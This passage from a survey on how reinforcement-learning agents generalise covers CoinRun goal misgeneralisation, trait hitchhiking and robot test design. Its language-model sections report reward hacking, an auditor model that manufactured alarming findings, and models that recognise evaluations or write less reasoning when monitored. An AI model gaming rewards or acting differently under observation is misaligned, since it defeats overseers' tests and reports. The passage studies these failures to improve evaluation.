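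That combination, however, used a solver to calculate the best possible score for each level, and such solvers are rarely available outside simple games. A more practical version estimates the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. In a Keys and Chests game, agents seldom happened to score highly on distinguishing levels, so the estimate was too low, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary randomisation.

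Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the training system can generate levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct in them. When the original mix had no such levels, their method still worked if the adversary could create some by editing existing ones. Regret can't distinguish the goals if nothing available before deployment does.

### Asking a mentor

An agent might instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin at the end of the level on 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. When the agent asked for help, a second agent that had trained on such levels chose the next action.

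In one set of methods, the agent asked for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next action compared with training. This always improved its results, but most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin came into view. Asking just as often but at random moments worked significantly better, presumably because some of the help arrived early enough to matter. Asking in response to unusual images, or to unusual activity in the agent's network, worked about as well as asking at random.

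To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. The policy that received the game image called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the agent's internal features called 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The researchers infer that the agent's network does not represent the coin.

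The evidence is indirect, since the second policy might have failed to find information that was there. If the inference is right, though, the agent can't tell whether there is a coin, so "the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin" describes it poorly. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the failure would count as goal misgeneralisation only if a little extra training could teach the agent to collect displaced coins. A warning system that relies on the agent's own uncertainty would also miss the change that matters here, the coin's new position.

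*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, turns the problem into a benchmark in which agents have to learn when to hand over control to an expert they never encountered in training.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could object that calling "go right" the CoinRun agent's goal only redescribes its behaviour. Any finite set of runs is consistent with many goals, and an observer can always pick one afterwards. Shah and colleagues partly accept this objection, since their definition does not require a goal inside the network, only behaviour that amounts to doing some task well.

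A goal inferred from an agent's behaviour in some situations can predict its behaviour in others. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents that had each learned to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Training did not require these choices to be consistent.

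The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

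They also predicted preferences from training history alone. Their model assigns values to features such as "red" and "cross" and updates them as training would. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when the second object shared no feature with the first. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects an agent trained on.

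This answers the claim that goals add nothing, at least in these mazes, but it doesn't establish that each agent has one goal in any deeper sense. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. Brown and Young's agents tended to favour shape over colour, while Langosco and colleagues found the reverse, so neither preference is a general rule.

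### How to separate the candidates

A useful way to test an agent is to list goals that all fit its training record, then find a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, at least three goals fit the record. Moving the coin rules out one, and Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the other two by making the end wall permeable.

| Candidate goal | Coin at the end | Coin partway along | Permeable end wall |
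|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Runs to the end | Stops at the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Passes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran past the coin | Passed through in all 114 cases |

The agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. The two outputs therefore suggested different substitutes for the coin, which is a good reason to test what an agent does even after inspecting what it computes.

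The test should leave the agent's skills usable, because if a new level is also harder, a low score could mean either that the agent lacks the skill or that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore changed Atari games in ways that mostly made them easier. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. In one variant, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for someone watching the ball, but an earlier study had found that altering the opponent's behaviour lowers agents' scores. Across about 30 variants of 17 games, every type of agent performed worse, though one type remained above expert human level on average.

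The Pong agent looks more like it is relying on an unreliable cue than pursuing a wrong goal, because it still appears to be trying to return the ball. A tester needs to record what the agent does competently after the change, as well as how far its score falls. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this by plotting each agent's preference against the time it took to reach any object, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

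Some policies, unlike those of large neural networks, are simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. In training, the goal and a patch of lava never moved. Inspecting the tree revealed, before any test, that the agent depended on those positions. Moving the goal and lava confirmed this, as the agent got stuck. This may be because its skills failed in the new layout, not because it had learned the wrong goal.

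### Surprising successes need the same test

An agent may touch a coin only because it lies on the agent's route, which can be tested by making the coin invisible. If a CoinRun agent collects 40 of 100 displaced coins and still touches 38 in the same levels when they are invisible, seeing the coin makes little difference. When Shah and colleagues ran this comparison, their agent earned nearly the same reward either way, so its apparent successes were accidents on the way to the end of the level. In Langosco and colleagues' version, agents collected the coin somewhat more often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin influenced them at least slightly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% preference for an object as a complete preference.

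The same reasoning applies to the more impressive results in earlier sections. The racing drone that followed gates as they moved passed a separating test, because a policy that had memorised the gates' positions would have flown to the old ones. Hiding the stop lines from the Tartu cars was another such test, and it ruled out the explanation that the cars were obeying the signs. Nobody has run such a test on the cars that stopped for pedestrians waiting at the kerb. A tester could place an object with the size and speed of a waiting pedestrian beside a road with no crosswalk. If the cars stopped there just as often, they would be reacting to slow objects near the road, and their good record at crosswalks would be little evidence of how they treat people elsewhere.

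## Do language models carry behaviour beyond the tasks they were rewarded on?

The self-play cars began training with random weights, so all their habits came from their own practice. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with most of its habits already in place. Its developers first pretrain it, which means adjusting its weights to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text. That text includes honest answers, flattering answers, sound engineering, and stories about machines that deceive their owners.

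Reinforcement learning then works on a model that can already write. The observation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, each action adds another fragment, and the reward usually arrives when the response is complete. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), draws several responses to the same prompt and gives response i the score

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

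Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are correct and earn 1 point each, the correct ones score 1.73 and the rest −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. Anyone with ANYmal's training records could confirm that the simulator contained no mud, but a language model's pretraining text may contain plenty of flattery even if its reinforcement-learning tasks contain none. An unrewarded behaviour seen after reinforcement learning may just have become more frequent, so the useful comparison is with the same model just before that stage.

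### How much was there already?

*Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that many slightly different versions of a pretrained model's weights specialise in different tasks. Its method, RandOpt, makes random changes to the weights, checks which of the altered copies do well, and combines their predictions. If random changes are enough to find a specialist, most of its ability must have come from pretraining.

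Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, measured what reinforcement learning had added to search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering. The training had raised the agents' accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. Selvendran divided the job into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. In each run, either the trained model or its earlier version filled each role, giving 16 combinations.

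A role's credit, called its Shapley value, is the average gain from switching that role from the old model to the trained one, taken over every order in which the roles could be switched. Suppose there were only two roles, reasoning and extraction, and the old model scored 20 points doing both. Switching only reasoning raises the score to 30, switching only extraction raises it to 40, and switching both raises it to 60. Reasoning adds 10 points if it is switched first and 20 if it is switched second, so its credit is 15. Extraction gets the remaining 25 points of the 40-point gain.

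Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the real gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, more of the gain came from answer extraction and less from reasoning. Smaller models without instruction training gained mostly from the combination of better reasoning and better search decisions. The size of the gain also depended on how often the model had given a valid answer before training. A 30-point rise on a search benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at searching, and an evaluator who expects the improvement to carry over to another search engine should find out which of these roles improved.

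A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning also affect which of several equally rewarded behaviours becomes most common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If two ways of solving a problem earn the same reward, but the model uses one in 10% of responses and the other in 1%, training reinforces the first about ten times as often. Its lead therefore grows even though the reward doesn't favour it.

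A rare enough behaviour may never occur during training, so it may never be rewarded. A behaviour that appears in one response per million has about a 5% chance of occurring at least once in 50,000 responses. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. Two developers could use identical tasks and rewards and still get models with different habits, because their starting models differed.

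### Good behaviour in fields outside training

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour beyond the tasks it rewards. They wrote realistic conversations to train and measure traits such as honesty, openness to correction, and concern for human welfare. The conversations covered health, education, law, engineering and other fields, and each made a trait harder to maintain, for instance by giving the model competing incentives.

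The researchers added a small amount of this material to a realistic training run, then tested the model on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. On over 80% of them, it did better than a model trained with the same amount of computing.

That is broad transfer, but the percentage is only the share of benchmarks that improved. A gain of half a point counts as much as a gain of twenty, and benchmarks that measure similar things tend to rise together. OpenAI also hasn't released the details of its training conversations, so outsiders can't check how much the benchmarks differ from them.

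In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and published their data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 51,200 responses in all. The model showed more of the trained traits in fields held out of training and improved on alignment benchmarks. It was also harder to push into a harmful persona with prompts.

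Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but the one clear success outside OpenAI used an OpenAI model, so it isn't yet safe to assume that the recipe works on every capable model.

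### An auditor that first learned to cheat

In a narrower kind of transfer, the model does the same job on different material. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to question other models and find hidden behaviours. The researchers planted these in the other models' system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

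Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that graded each of the auditor's investigations on its own. One was higher for more concerning findings, and the other was a yes-or-no reward for targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor hacked both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to exploit.

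They also used targets with nothing planted in them for half of the training, and found that these were necessary to keep false alarms low. An auditor trained only on targets with something planted in them is never rewarded for reporting that it found nothing, much as a CoinRun agent is never rewarded for looking elsewhere if the coin is always at the far right.

After three passes through the training data, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality on held-out evaluations, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model. Its score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, even though the researchers did not optimise realism separately. (The judge may have preferred realistic investigations anyway.)

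The skill also carried over to AuditBench, whose targets acquired their hidden behaviours through further training rather than a prompt. There the auditor used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of the software it had trained with. This is good evidence that it had learned more than how to get a target to reveal its system prompt. However, the failed rewards show that the same procedure could easily have produced an auditor that tends to make false accusations against any new target.

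### Traits that rise along with the reward

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, worked with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. They aim to find and remove the pressure that makes a bad trait more common. Apollo also hopes that measurements will give people a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

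A separate paper derives an equation for this kind of change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give every response a trait score s, which might be 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's responses. For each response, ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new trait level is then the old average with every response weighted by ω, and since ω itself averages 1,

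change in T = average of ω·s − (average of ω)·(average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when the responses that training makes more likely tend to have the trait. If a response's score can itself change, as it can when s measures activity inside the network, the equation needs a second term, the average of ω times the change in s. The full version is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki and colleagues say that a trait "hitchhikes" when it spreads or shrinks in this way without being a target of the reward.

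A hypothetical model answers multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt includes a hint from someone else. Only correct answers earn a reward. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Out of 100 answers | Hints usually right | Hints usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match the hint and are correct | 30 | 10 |
| Match the hint and are wrong | 10 | 30 |
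| Differ from the hint and are correct | 20 | 40 |
| Differ from the hint and are wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Match the hint before the step | 40 | 40 |
| Match the hint after the step | 44 | 36 |

In the first column, 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 44, so Cov(ω, s) is 0.04. In the second it is −0.04. The reward and the model's initial accuracy are the same in both columns, but agreement with the hint increases in the first and decreases in the second.

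Soubki and colleagues ran a real version with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They varied how often the training hints were right and trained three models at each level, using 1,600 questions per model. They then tested each model on 512 questions, giving every question two different wrong hints. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named a different wrong one.

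| Accuracy of training hints | Models that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Hints started to cause trouble once they were more accurate than a random guess, which is right 25% of the time with four options. But following the hints was never the best policy. Models trained without them learned to answer 99% of the sums correctly, while a model that always followed hints that were right half the time would get only half the available reward.

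A model could get stuck following the hint because of how GRPO scores responses. Once it follows the hint in all eight responses to a question, all eight earn the same reward, so their scores are zero and training does not correct the behaviour. Following the hint may have become dominant first because it was easier to learn than arithmetic. The models trained with identical settings also ended up behaving differently from one another, as the maze agents did when they chose between colour and shape.

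The equation's estimates of the change in sycophancy came within 0.016 of direct measurements. The close match confirms that the sampling was adequate, but it is weaker support than it seems, because the equation is an identity that holds for any change in a model's probabilities, and ω comes from the model after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as an accounting method, not a forecast. An evaluator would most like to know why rewarding correct answers on one set of questions makes a model follow bad hints on another. The equation doesn't explain this transfer, because ω already includes it.

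Their second experiment comes closer to prediction. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on mathematical word problems and tracked 15 features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. The five features that had correlated most positively with reward before training generally became more active, and the five with the most negative correlations became less active. Five with almost no correlation changed little. The early correlation therefore gave some indication of whether a feature would become more or less active, but not of how much.

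Most of that movement happened in the first three to five of the 20 training steps, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training. Unlike a single test at the end, this would show when a trait appeared and which tasks the model was practising at the time.

### Does reward hacking spread?

Hint-following stayed within arithmetic. More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks might start to misbehave in unrelated ones. According to Soubki and colleagues, an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), showed that reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly, in ways it wasn't trained to. Hu, Ward and colleagues are more cautious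 in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), writing that research suggests reward hacking "could generalize" to behaviours including deception, sabotage of research and autonomous cyberattacks.

One proposed explanation is that training reinforces the internal features behind a response as well as the response itself. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses this as the entangled generalisation hypothesis. If a model cheats on a programming test using features that also produce dishonest characters in fiction, rewarding the cheat might strengthen those features everywhere. Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, but their experiments don't test this because they tracked only hint-following and unlabelled internal features.

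If the explanation is right, stopping the first cheat matters more than its own cost would suggest. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ · (score for the unwanted trait)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Hu and colleagues point out a problem with penalties of this kind. The monitor that detects the bad behaviour makes mistakes, and training against its verdicts can reinforce hacks that it misses. A falling count of detected hacks might then mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that the monitor has stopped noticing.

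When the monitor flags a response, their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from it to a designated set of weights instead of penalising the hack. The researchers delete those weights afterwards. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking, including some hacks that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The models were small and the monitors simple, so it is not yet known whether the method works at the scale of a commercial model.

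Varied training helped robots and drones cope with new conditions, but it may have a drawback for language models. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to examine when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about the reward itself, over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity lets it dominate even when it starts out very rare. A likely reason is that a habit suited to one task earns reward only in that task, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in every task. The paper presents this as a hypothesis based on a simplified calculation. This form of transfer would be particularly awkward because a model that works out what graders want would probably do well on tests too.

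### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a racing drone, which cannot tell a test flight from any other, a language model may be able to recognise a test, because it was trained on text about AI evaluations and an artificial scenario may resemble them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this could mislead a tester. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. On a test of how it tends to behave, it might appear more honest or cooperative than it would be in use, especially if its reasoning treats good behaviour as a condition of release.

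On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

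In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. According to the same report, agents in OpenAI's own tests wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

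A simple calculation shows when recognition distorts a result. Let q be the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and let f₁ and f₀ be its failure rates with and without that belief. Then

overall failure rate = q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₀

Suppose a model never fails when it classifies a run as a test and fails 5% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, testers will record a failure rate of 0.2%. If it classifies only 10% of runs in real use as tests, the failure rate there will be 4.5%, more than twenty times as high. The two rates would match if the classification didn't affect the model's behaviour, or if it were just as common in real use.

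AISI's 96% figure doesn't provide the numbers needed for this calculation. A model that considers whether a run is a test may not conclude that it is, and may behave exactly as it would have anyway. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model wonders whether it is being tested in ordinary use, and it comes from one model in one test, so it can't be generalised to all language models.

A low figure would not be entirely reassuring either, since models don't write down everything they compute. AISI found that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recognising a test seems to need much less computation than this, so a model could presumably do it without mentioning it.

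In the worst case, a model's ability to recognise tests makes most of its test record worthless. A thousand runs without a failure would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the model had recognised 960 of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 would count, and the failure rate could be as high as about 7%. Those 40 might also be a poor guide to ordinary use, since they could be the shortest or simplest runs, with the fewest clues that they were tests and the fewest chances to fail.

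## How can an evaluator measure behaviour beyond training?

In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation and tested it on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The robot climbed a 30 cm obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts. Four other controllers, including the robot's built-in one, each failed all 20 attempts.

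To judge whether this is behaviour beyond training, an evaluator has to know which obstacles the controller practised on, what counted as a success, what caused it, and how far to trust a result of 17 out of 20. Some of this work has to come before the test, because nobody can reconstruct training records that the developers never kept, and a pass mark chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any result.

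### Record what training contained

The simulated obstacles were 5 to 27.5 cm high, so the 30 cm obstacle was only 2.5 cm above the trained range. The robot also climbed tiled stairs. Their 15.5 cm steps were well within the trained range, but the tiles were more slippery than any surface in training, with a coefficient of friction of 0.38 compared with at least 0.5 in the simulator.

These ranges leave out the conditions used to select the controllers. Wu and colleagues trained three copies of each controller they compared, except the built-in one. They then scored the copies in a second simulator, where friction went as low as 0.2, and kept the best copy of each. No copy learned from those slippery runs, but the selection favoured copies that could cope with them.

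An evaluator should list every condition that influenced the choice of policy, along with the sampled ranges, starting states, reward terms and limits. The list should also include the control rate and the length of the observation history. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that changing either changes the system under test.

### Show that the condition or manoeuvre was absent

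For a quantity such as friction, an evaluator can tell whether a test goes beyond training by comparing the test value with the trained range. Generated worlds need a different check, because two random seeds can produce the same map. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) computed a hash for every map in a small grid game. A hash is a short code calculated from the complete layout, so identical maps have identical codes. Reveron-Fonseca removed the duplicates, then kept 64 further maps sealed until the analysis plan was final.

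A hash detects only exact copies. If one wall moves by one square, the hash changes completely, although the agent may play the map exactly as before. To detect near-copies, an evaluator can record the agent's trajectory, measure its distance from each training trajectory and keep the smallest.

That distance means little without a scale. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) divides it by the average distance between two training observations. *High-Resolution Dynamic Functional Connectivity Generation with Graph-Variate Flow Matching* (2026), which generates synthetic brain-activity data, uses a rule that would also suit robots. It calls a new sample a near-copy if it is closer to the training data than 95% of training samples are to their nearest neighbours. To claim novelty, an evaluator could require a run to be further from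 the training data than 95% of training runs are from their nearest neighbours.

Distance can also expose a skill that is really replay. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot arm to grasp a cup by imitating 30 demonstrations. They then compared its movements in new situations with the demonstrations:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest demonstration) / (distance between the two nearest demonstrations)

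If the arm's movement is 1 cm from the nearest demonstration, and the two nearest demonstrations are 10 cm apart, the similarity is 0.9. A movement halfway between the two demonstrations would score 0.5. The scores stayed close to 1 even when the researchers put a picture of a cat or a dog in front of the camera. The arm was replaying memorised movements, and it handled new cup positions by selecting a suitable movement from those it had memorised.

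Checking whether a behaviour appeared in training is harder in reinforcement learning, because the agent produces its own training data, which may run to billions of steps. The humanoid GR-1 may have changed feet in mid-air thousands of times on simulated stones, even though the move looks like an improvised recovery. An evaluator could find out by saving a random sample of training runs and counting the hops.

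A task far from the training data may be hard for some other reason. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested imitation-trained policies on ten arrangements of objects. The two hardest arrangements, with success rates of 22% and 25%, were the furthest from the examples in the smallest training set. Across all ten, the correlation between distance and success was −0.63. But in the hardest arrangement a ball was also partly out of the camera's view, and ten arrangements are too few to separate the effect of distance from that of the hidden ball.

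### Fix the desired behaviour and the pass mark

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a buyer who can run a policy but can't inspect it. A run counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds a safety budget, which limits how much unsafe behaviour a run may contain. Both conditions are necessary. One policy for a simulated walking robot failed the task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A policy that ended every run immediately would stay within the budget but never complete the task.

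The pass mark matters as much as the definition. GS and colleagues set the safety budget at 100 and required a failure rate below 5%. They calculated an upper bound on the failure rate of their safest walking policy under each of nine combinations of disturbance. The bounds averaged 3.2% with a budget of 100, 37.6% with a budget of 50, and 79.5% with a budget of 25. The policy had trained with a cost limit of 25, so the budget of 100 was much looser than its training limit. They published the results for every budget, but a vendor who saw such results first could pick whichever budget the policy passed. The evaluator should therefore fix the budget in writing before the first run.

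### Vary one factor, then several

Kirk and colleagues recommend that test environments combine random generation with factors the experimenter can set directly. If a policy fails when friction drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the cause is fairly clear, whereas the level number doesn't explain a failure on level 4,817 of a generated game.

Single-factor tests come first because they are easy to interpret, but a policy can pass all of them and still fail when several things go wrong together. GS and colleagues disturbed the same walking policy's sensor readings, its commands, or both:

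| | Commands undisturbed | Commands disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors undisturbed | 0.8% of runs failed | 3.5% |
| Sensors disturbed | 3.1% | 6.4% |

The policy stays under the 5% mark with either disturbance alone, but not with both. The two effects roughly add up, so there is no unusual interaction between them.

The evaluator should report the result for each condition as well as the average. In another of their tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, the same training method produced a policy that failed in about 3% of runs with clean sensors, 39% with moderate sensor noise and 68% with strong noise. Noise in the robot's commands made almost no difference. The average over all nine combinations was 37%. A buyer who saw only this average would reject the policy, although it would meet the 5% mark on a robot with good sensors.

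A tester can find where performance fails by changing a factor until the success rate crosses a chosen level. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for a simulated robot arm and gives confidence intervals for the crossing points. The arm's success rate fell below 50% at a friction of about 0.49, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.55. For mass, the crossing point was 0.42 kg, but the interval ran from 0.10 to 0.75 kg because the effect of mass depended heavily on the other factors. These results would therefore support a limit on friction reasonably well, but not a limit on mass alone.

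Wu and colleagues use a binary search over ten difficulty levels, trying a harder level after a pass and an easier one after a failure. This takes at most four tests instead of ten, but it assumes that a policy that passes level 7 would also pass level 4. That is usually true of step heights, though a robot could have trouble with a particular height that catches its feet.

### Controls that identify the cause

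A policy may succeed in a new condition because the condition is easy. A good way to check is to run a conventional controller under the same change, provided the comparison is fair. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found that studies of quadrotor drones had often favoured the learned controller. It had trained on the right kind of flight path, with a clear objective and information about the path ahead, while the conventional controller lacked at least one of these advantages. When both had all three, the learned controller averaged 14.2 out of 15 and the conventional one 13.4. With an arm fixed to the drone, the conventional controller scored slightly higher, 13.8 to 13.6.

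The researchers then prepared both controllers in a simulator that left out the motors' delays and limits, and tested them with those effects included. The learned controller's score fell to 2.9, while the conventional controller scored 12.7. A score of 12.7 from the learned controller would have looked like impressive generalisation to anyone who hadn't run the conventional one. Training the learned controller with the delays and limits included raised its score to 13.1, which shows that leaving them out had caused the low score.

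Reveron-Fonseca's experiment shows that a convincing explanation can be mostly wrong. An agent had 32 steps to find a red ball on a grid and could see only the squares in front of it. Agents with memory succeeded 84% of the time and agents without it 59%. The obvious explanation was that agents needed to remember what they had seen. Reveron-Fonseca then trained more versions, some of which received the current time step as an extra input, and tested them on the sealed maps.

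| Agent | Success on sealed maps |
|---|---|
| With memory | 95.0% |
| Same network, memory erased at every step | 67.0% |
| Memory erased, but given the time step | 91.5% |
| Small network without memory | 61.9% |
| Small network without memory, but given the time step | 90.7% |

Erasing the memory shows that the agent needed it, and adding the time step shows what it mostly needed it for. The reward shrank with every step, so knowing how much time was left helped the agent learn. Reveron-Fonseca had decided beforehand that memory would count as the explanation only if it was worth at least 15 percentage points over a memory-free network of the same size with a clock. The difference was 3.3 points. It was statistically distinguishable from zero, and a less careful study might have reported it as a confirmation. (Both agents in the table that received the time step were later additions, so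 they are weaker evidence than the planned comparison.)

Hiding or moving a cue takes less work than removing a training ingredient, because it changes only the inputs to a finished policy, as when the Tartu researchers hid the stop lines. Removing an ingredient requires retraining. For example, to find out whether practice on tall obstacles explains the Go2's 30 cm climb, researchers could cap the simulated obstacles at 20 cm, retrain, and repeat the hardware test.

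### Retrain from several seeds and report them all

Ten thousand test runs of one policy still measure only one example of what its training method produces. The maze agents showed this by differing in whether they chose colour or shape. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point for language models, where test prompts are repeated measurements of one trained model, not independent repetitions of training. GS and colleagues trained a single policy for each method and task. Testing a single policy is enough to accept or reject the one a vendor has delivered, but not to decide which training method is safer.

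The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much results vary between training runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, each method needs about

n = 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

runs, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, uses a measured σ of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99. Training both methods from the same seeds helps if their results rise and fall together. Reveron-Fonseca's paired comparison needed 11 seeds to detect a difference of 10 points and 43 to detect 5.

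Few studies use that many. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared methods with 3 seeds and then with 20. With 3, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training and the ranking of the methods was unclear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 analysis of a set of Atari games, in which comparing average scores from five runs per game gave false positives more than half the time.

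Reducing each run to a yes or no makes the measurement even less reliable. Under Reveron-Fonseca's protocol, the task counted as "acquired" once an agent's success rate passed a threshold twice in a row. Rerunning the same saved agents with new random numbers changed that result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in this measure would take 93 seeds.

Selecting the best seed inflates a result. In the first part of Reveron-Fonseca's study, the scores of agents with memory had a standard deviation of 8.7 points between seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three seeds will be about 7 points above the average, and the best of ten about 13 points. Some of that lead is luck in the test and disappears when the same policy is tested again. The rest is a real advantage of that policy, but the next training run is unlikely to reproduce it.

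A fresh test removes the bias that comes from choosing a controller for a high score that may have been partly luck. Wu and colleagues chose their controller in simulation and then tested it on hardware, so the hardware results are a fair measure of it. Their simulation scores are less reliable because they also used those scores to choose which copy of each controller to keep.

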